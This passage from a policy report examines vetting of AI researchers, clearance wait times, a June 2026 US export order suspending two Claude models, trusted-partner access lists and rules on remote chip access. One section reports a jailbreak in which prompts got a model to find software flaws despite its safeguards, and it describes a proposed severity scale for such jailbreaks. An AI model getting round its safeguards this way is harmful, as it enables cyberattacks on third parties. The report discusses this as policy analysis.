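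The sponsor supplies the reason for access, which stops people from collecting clearances in case they prove useful. It also supervises the person, must report concerns, and ends their access if they leave.

An independent AI researcher usually has no such employer. She may be a doctoral student, a volunteer or the founder of a two-person evaluation group. A developer could sponsor her, but then the company whose model she wants to criticise would decide whether she could apply. A university could sponsor her, much as a registered laboratory takes responsibility for its select agent staff. That would help the Brazilian student, but not a researcher without an institution.

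Foreign researchers face a separate problem because a sponsor can't make them citizens. Export law can also exclude foreign nationals inside the United States, as an order in June 2026 did for two Claude models. Governments could reduce the problem by recognising one another's checks. Under security agreements, the United States already accepts clearances that some allies grant to their own citizens, so a British evaluator could be vetted in Britain. China has no such agreement with the United States, and a large share of the world's AI researchers live there.

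AI laboratories could vet researchers without copying the security clearance system. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based checks would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. These checks could consider nationality alongside a person's funding, current obligations and past conduct. Some records would still be unavailable, but investigators could respond with closer supervision instead of an automatic refusal.

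### An estimate of the vetting load

Published clearance times give a rough idea of how long researchers would wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives averages for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March). High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took 148 days from start to finish, compared with the government's target of 75 days. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took 85 days, compared with a target of 40.

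The estimate uses these assumptions:

- 500 researchers need model weights and go through the high-risk check. This is a little below McAleese's count of technical safety researchers and is probably generous, since many of them don't need weights.
- 22,000 researchers need hosted access and go through the moderate-risk check. This is about a tenth of the American AI authors and inventors.
- All of them apply at once, wait for the average time and pass.
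- The extra applications don't slow the queue.
- Citizenship doesn't matter.

The total wait is the number of people multiplied by the average wait. The last column compares each group with the 964,138 clearance approvals, including renewals, that ODNI counted in fiscal 2019.

| Group | People | Average wait | Total wait | Share of 2019 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, high-risk check | 500 | 148 days | 74,000 days, or about 200 years | 0.05% |
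| Hosted access, moderate-risk check | 22,000 | 85 days | 1.87 million days, or about 5,100 years | 2.3% |
| Hosted access, high-risk check | 22,000 | 148 days | 3.26 million days, or about 8,900 years | 2.3% |

The government could easily handle the smaller group. The larger group would be a small part of a year's work, but its 22,000 cases would add about 14% to the queue. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the investigations, had more than 152,000 cases pending in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The assumption that the queue wouldn't slow is therefore reasonable for the weights group but optimistic for the larger one.

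Researchers can do other work while they wait, so the totals measure delayed access rather than lost labour. The delay still matters, because Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by about four months, which is less than the 148 days a high-risk check takes.

A researcher would wait only once if her approval also covered later models. Security clearances already work this way to some extent. When a vetted person moves to another organisation within the Department of War, officials take about two days to accept the earlier decision. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate verification programmes, so a researcher who wants to compare their models may have to go through both. A shared approval would spare her the second check, but a mistaken refusal would then deny her access to both companies' models.

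The waits are probably underestimates because they cover only the fastest 90% of cases. In the council's figures for investigations alone, including the slowest tenth raised the high-risk average from 67 days to 82 and the moderate-risk average from 49 to 57. If the full process lengthened in proportion, the high-risk wait would be about 181 days and the moderate-risk wait about 99.

The government's figures have also been unreliable. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 42 statistics on clearance times from 2024 for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) and found 36 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from a calculation that made the process look faster than it was. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 on, so the 148-day and 85-day figures should not contain that error.

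Processing times also change quickly. The average for high-risk cases fell from 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 148 in the next, according to the Performance Accountability Council. About 80% of government workers start before the final decision, on a preliminary determination that relies on fingerprints and a few other quick checks. A developer could similarly let researchers query the ordinary model at once and give them deeper access later.

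The assumption about citizenship makes the biggest difference. About 185 of the 500 researchers would have American first degrees if their origins matched those of MacroPolo's top-tier researchers in US institutions, and about 60 would if they matched those of the people at NeurIPS 2025. If first degrees are used as a proxy for citizenship, a strict citizenship rule would exclude between 315 and 440 of the 500 before any investigation began, so faster processing would not help them.

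### Vetting only the deepest tier

Supporters of graded access can reply that only the minority of researchers who receive weights would need a background investigation. Everyone else could use hosted access with an identity check and monitoring. In the estimate, this would cut the total wait by about 96%.

The "deepest" access has to include more than weights, though, because a hosted model without safeguards can also give someone dangerous instructions. If 2,000 of the 22,000 hosted users needed such a model and also went through the high-risk check, the total wait would be 370,000 days, still about 80% less than if everyone in both groups were vetted.

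Whether vetting should be limited to the deepest tier of access depends partly on how many studies need that tier. AISI says that some safety research requires weights, but that could mean 1% of studies or 30%, and limiting vetting would save much less time if the share were close to 30%. Developers could publish how many requests they receive for weights, fine-tuning and models without safeguards, and how many of those studies could have used shallower access.

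It also depends on how much harm vetting prevents at each level. A simple test is:

break-even harm = average wait × people vetted for each serious misuse prevented

If vetting prevents one serious misuse for every 5,000 people checked, the high-risk check delays access by a total of 740,000 person-days for each misuse it prevents, and the moderate-risk check by 425,000. Each check is worthwhile only if the misuse would do more harm than the delay to research. Preventing a leak of model weights could easily justify the delay, since nobody can recall leaked weights. Preventing misuse of a hosted model may not, if the developer can spot the misuse early and close the account.

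The rate of one in 5,000 is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. It is hard to measure, as the select agent programme shows. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the ninth item was recovered. The absence of reported thefts could mean that the FBI's checks keep thieves out, that locks and inventories stop them, or that very few scientists want to steal a pathogen. The 18 refusals don't settle the question either, because someone can fail the check over an old conviction without planning to misuse the agent.

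Past misuse of hosted models somewhat supports using lighter checks on their users. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the state-sponsored hackers posed as a security firm. Better identity checks and monitoring address both kinds of deception. A background investigation would help mainly against people who use their real names and have something alarming in their past. The case for investigating hosted users would be stronger if developers found many such people among those they had already caught misusing models.

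## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, whatever their qualifications, from using two of Anthropic's models. The order lasted 18 days and is the closest thing so far to a real test of a nationality rule for AI access.

The order applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. It did not cover any other Anthropic model, including Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing partners in April. Some reports call Mythos 5 simply "Mythos", so it is easy to confuse with Mythos Preview.

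### From release to shutdown

Ten days before the order barring foreign nationals, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409. Besides the voluntary 30-day tests, developers could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get new models early. Trump specified that nothing in that part of Executive Order 14409 authorised mandatory licences for releasing AI models.

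Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or give it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

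The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
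| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for other partners |

### Deemed exports

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in Arizona shows controlled chip-making technology to an Indian colleague, their employer has exported it to India and may need a licence. Permanent US residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons.

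American companies and universities have worked with this rule for decades. It is less strict than a security clearance because it depends on the technology and the person's country rather than on a judgement of their loyalty. A foreign researcher can work with uncontrolled technology freely and with controlled technology under a licence.

The deemed export rule is harder to apply to a hosted model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) points out that a hosted model's weights never leave the United States. Customers abroad can use its capabilities without possessing the technology. A foreign customer in California doesn't possess it either, so calling her access a deemed export treats using a model like receiving technical knowledge.

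Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

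The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that the power covered a hosted model, since the export regulations did not control remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and that legal question was still open when the department lifted the controls.

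### Four reported reasons

The government did not publish the letter, and officials, some speaking anonymously, gave several explanations. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration, according to Reddie. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that the NSA separately raised a similar concern.

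In the letter, Lutnick mentioned a different danger. Reuters reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg read the same letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, but noted that Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He apparently named a risk without giving evidence that anyone was about to use the models this way.

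Mint also reports that the administration objected to "Mythos" access for a South Korean telecommunications company that it believed had ties to China. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so "Mythos" may refer to Mythos Preview. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust in the company.

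A nationality rule does little about most of these problems. An American criminal can bypass a safeguard with the same prompts as a foreign criminal, so the remedy is a better safeguard. Anthropic could have dealt with the South Korean company by checking its partners more carefully or closing one account. Only the fear of foreign military intelligence is obviously connected to nationality. But the order also covered foreigners such as a nurse in Lyon, and an intelligence officer in Beijing could have opened an account under an American name, much as the companies accused of distilling Claude used fraudulent accounts. If the order kept any spies out, that was because Anthropic had shut off access for everyone.

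Some observers suspected the government was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The suspicion is hard to test, but officials soon took an interest in OpenAI's customers too, which suggests they were worried about more than one company.

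### The replies from Anthropic and security experts

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic understood the method to consist mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow finding, nobody could release new frontier models. It said that government testers, AISI and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

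Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Many of them work for companies that could use such models for defence, so they stood to gain from access. But they would also have to deal with the attacks if the models were dangerous, and they still opposed the shutdown.

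Part of the dispute came from the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. By 30 June, when the controls ended, Anthropic had started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
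- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure, because several weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this might have given officials a threshold for acting, but Anthropic and its partners would be grading their own products unless someone outside the industry did the scoring.

### Access returns through employers

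The first people to regain access got it through their employers. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, and attached a list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these institutions, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees.

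Within two weeks, the government had dropped the nationality test for anyone with an approved American employer. A Chinese engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, while a British professor at a British university could not. This arrangement is closer to the select agent rules than to a security clearance, since both schemes approve an institution first and let foreign scientists work there. But the select agent rules also require an FBI records check on each person, and nobody reported a comparable check on employees of the approved institutions.

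The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The visible technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help. It blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

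The new classifier applied to users of every nationality, so its usefulness is not evidence that barring foreign nationals made anyone safer, though the shutdown probably made Anthropic build it faster.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work with official testers, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Executive Order 14409 had made this kind of cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because its main product had just been unavailable for more than two weeks. RUSI warns that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate such terms alone.

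### How far the episode tests a rule for researchers

The June order was a sudden, blanket restriction on a public product. A scheme planned in advance for vetted researchers would differ in ways that affect the result.

Anthropic could not check nationality because it had hundreds of millions of users and no warning. A developer that gives deep access to 500 researchers could ask each of them for a passport. Some verification programmes for security researchers already check government identity documents. The shutdown therefore shows that a developer needs to know who its users are before a nationality rule takes effect, not that such a rule is impossible to enforce.

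The episode is also weak evidence of how much research a lasting ban would prevent. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few long studies could have depended on it, and researchers could still use Anthropic's older models. A ban on a model that scientists had studied for a year would interrupt far more work. Nobody appears to have counted the safety studies that stopped in June, or any attacks the order prevented.

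The damage to researchers' confidence may last longer than the order did. Anyone planning to use a hosted American model now knows that access can end within hours, on grounds that the government need not publish. RUSI argues that this will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Several of the national projects it lists began before June, so the order can't have caused them. But a foreign researcher who downloads an open model avoids the risk of losing access, along with any vetting and monitoring that a hosted developer would have applied.

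### Vetting foreign staff by risk

Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a risk-based framework for vetting foreign nationals who need sensitive access, mainly employees of American AI companies. Citing The Information, they report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Such a ban would have hurt the companies it was meant to protect, because so many of the leading researchers in American laboratories come from abroad.

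The government had already taken a step towards their proposal. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models. The help listed included vetting staff, which companies can otherwise do only by such means as checking degrees and calling former employers, without access to intelligence files.

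Khawam and Schnabel also point out that a model's answer can sometimes contain export-controlled technology, a legal problem that would remain even if the government never restricted a whole model again. The risk is greatest for staff who work with unreleased models, weights, source code or safety tests. If a foreign employee tests whether a model can design a chemical weapon and it gives a good answer, the company may have released controlled information to that employee, even though the model itself needs no licence.

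The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators. If the Brazilian student tests whether a model can still explain how to grow dangerous viruses, its answers might give her controlled information. The developer could avoid most of that legal risk, along with the physical risk, by running the questions itself and sending her only the scores. Risk-based vetting could then focus on studies in which a researcher has to read the dangerous answers.

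She would still need a sponsor, so the proposal would probably help her less than it would help a foreign engineer with a large American employer.

### Government-approved customers

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a public order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor. Mint reports that officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release.

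Semafor interpreted these events as the start of a new regulatory regime. The regime's central instrument was the trusted-partner list foreseen in Executive Order 14409, but companies had trouble finding out how the list worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

The government's testing framework did not clear this up, because the administration kept it confidential. CBS News reported in September that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to the White House asking for its release. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", but no outsider could check what the review had involved.

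In this respect the new arrangements were less open than the older regimes. A scientist who wants to work with anthrax can look up which agents are regulated, what her laboratory must do to register and what would disqualify her. Someone seeking a security clearance can read the 13 guidelines adjudicators apply. RUSI makes a similar contrast with the European Union, where the AI Act publicly sets out officials' powers to request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them.

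The government has good reason to keep some details secret, since a classified test of hacking skills would lose value if developers could train their models on it or attackers could study it. But it could still publish who may apply to be a trusted partner, how long a decision takes and how to appeal, because none of this would reveal the test questions.

### British testers lose early access

The restrictions soon affected AISI, a government body in an allied country. It was unable to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, though American organisations did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to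 the model.

Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said it was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published.

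The exclusion was partial. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and it said it was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The reported request was also for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a delay can make a test much less useful, because a developer can change a model's safeguards more easily before release than after millions of people are using it.

AISI is also an unlikely target for a rule meant to keep models from hostile states. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and its work on simulated networks produced some of the best public evidence on how well models can hack. If AISI does not test a model, the remaining testers are more likely to all overlook the same problems. The rules for new models had no published equivalent of the agreements that let the United States accept an ally's security clearances.

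UK officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Commercial motives may have contributed, but if the Politico report is right, the government was at least encouraging the companies to put American testers first.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November the Commerce Department addressed remote access again, this time to chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

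Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide substantial computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "substantial" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 is rated at just under 16,000, so about 760 would reach the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre may need permission if it starts providing such access with chips it already owns.

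This rule is more workable than the June order. It has a published threshold, the public can comment on it, and it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered rather than on each user's passport. A data centre that rents out hundreds of expensive chips has far fewer customers to check than a public chatbot. A Chinese doctoral student at a Canadian university would not fall under the restriction simply because of her nationality.

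The legal basis may still be open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American companies. The student in Brazil could become more dependent on hosted access, because her university might find it harder to buy the hardware to run a large open model itself.

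It also formally ended most of the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which had created 4E091, an export classification for model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The control did not cover models whose weights were already public, since nobody could contain them. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so removing 4E091 changed the law more than developers' behaviour.

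The classification was probably the only American export control written specifically for model weights. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Reddie mentions another, though neither says there was no other. Weights are the part of a model that a developer can't take back, yet the United States has now withdrawn its published rule for exporting them and added one for rented chips.

The Commerce Department can still restrict an individual model by letter. It based the June order on its powers under the 2018 act, not on 4E091, and the November rule did not change the act. A foreign researcher who begins a study on a new American model cannot find out from any published rule whether the government might cut off her access or how she could ask for it back.
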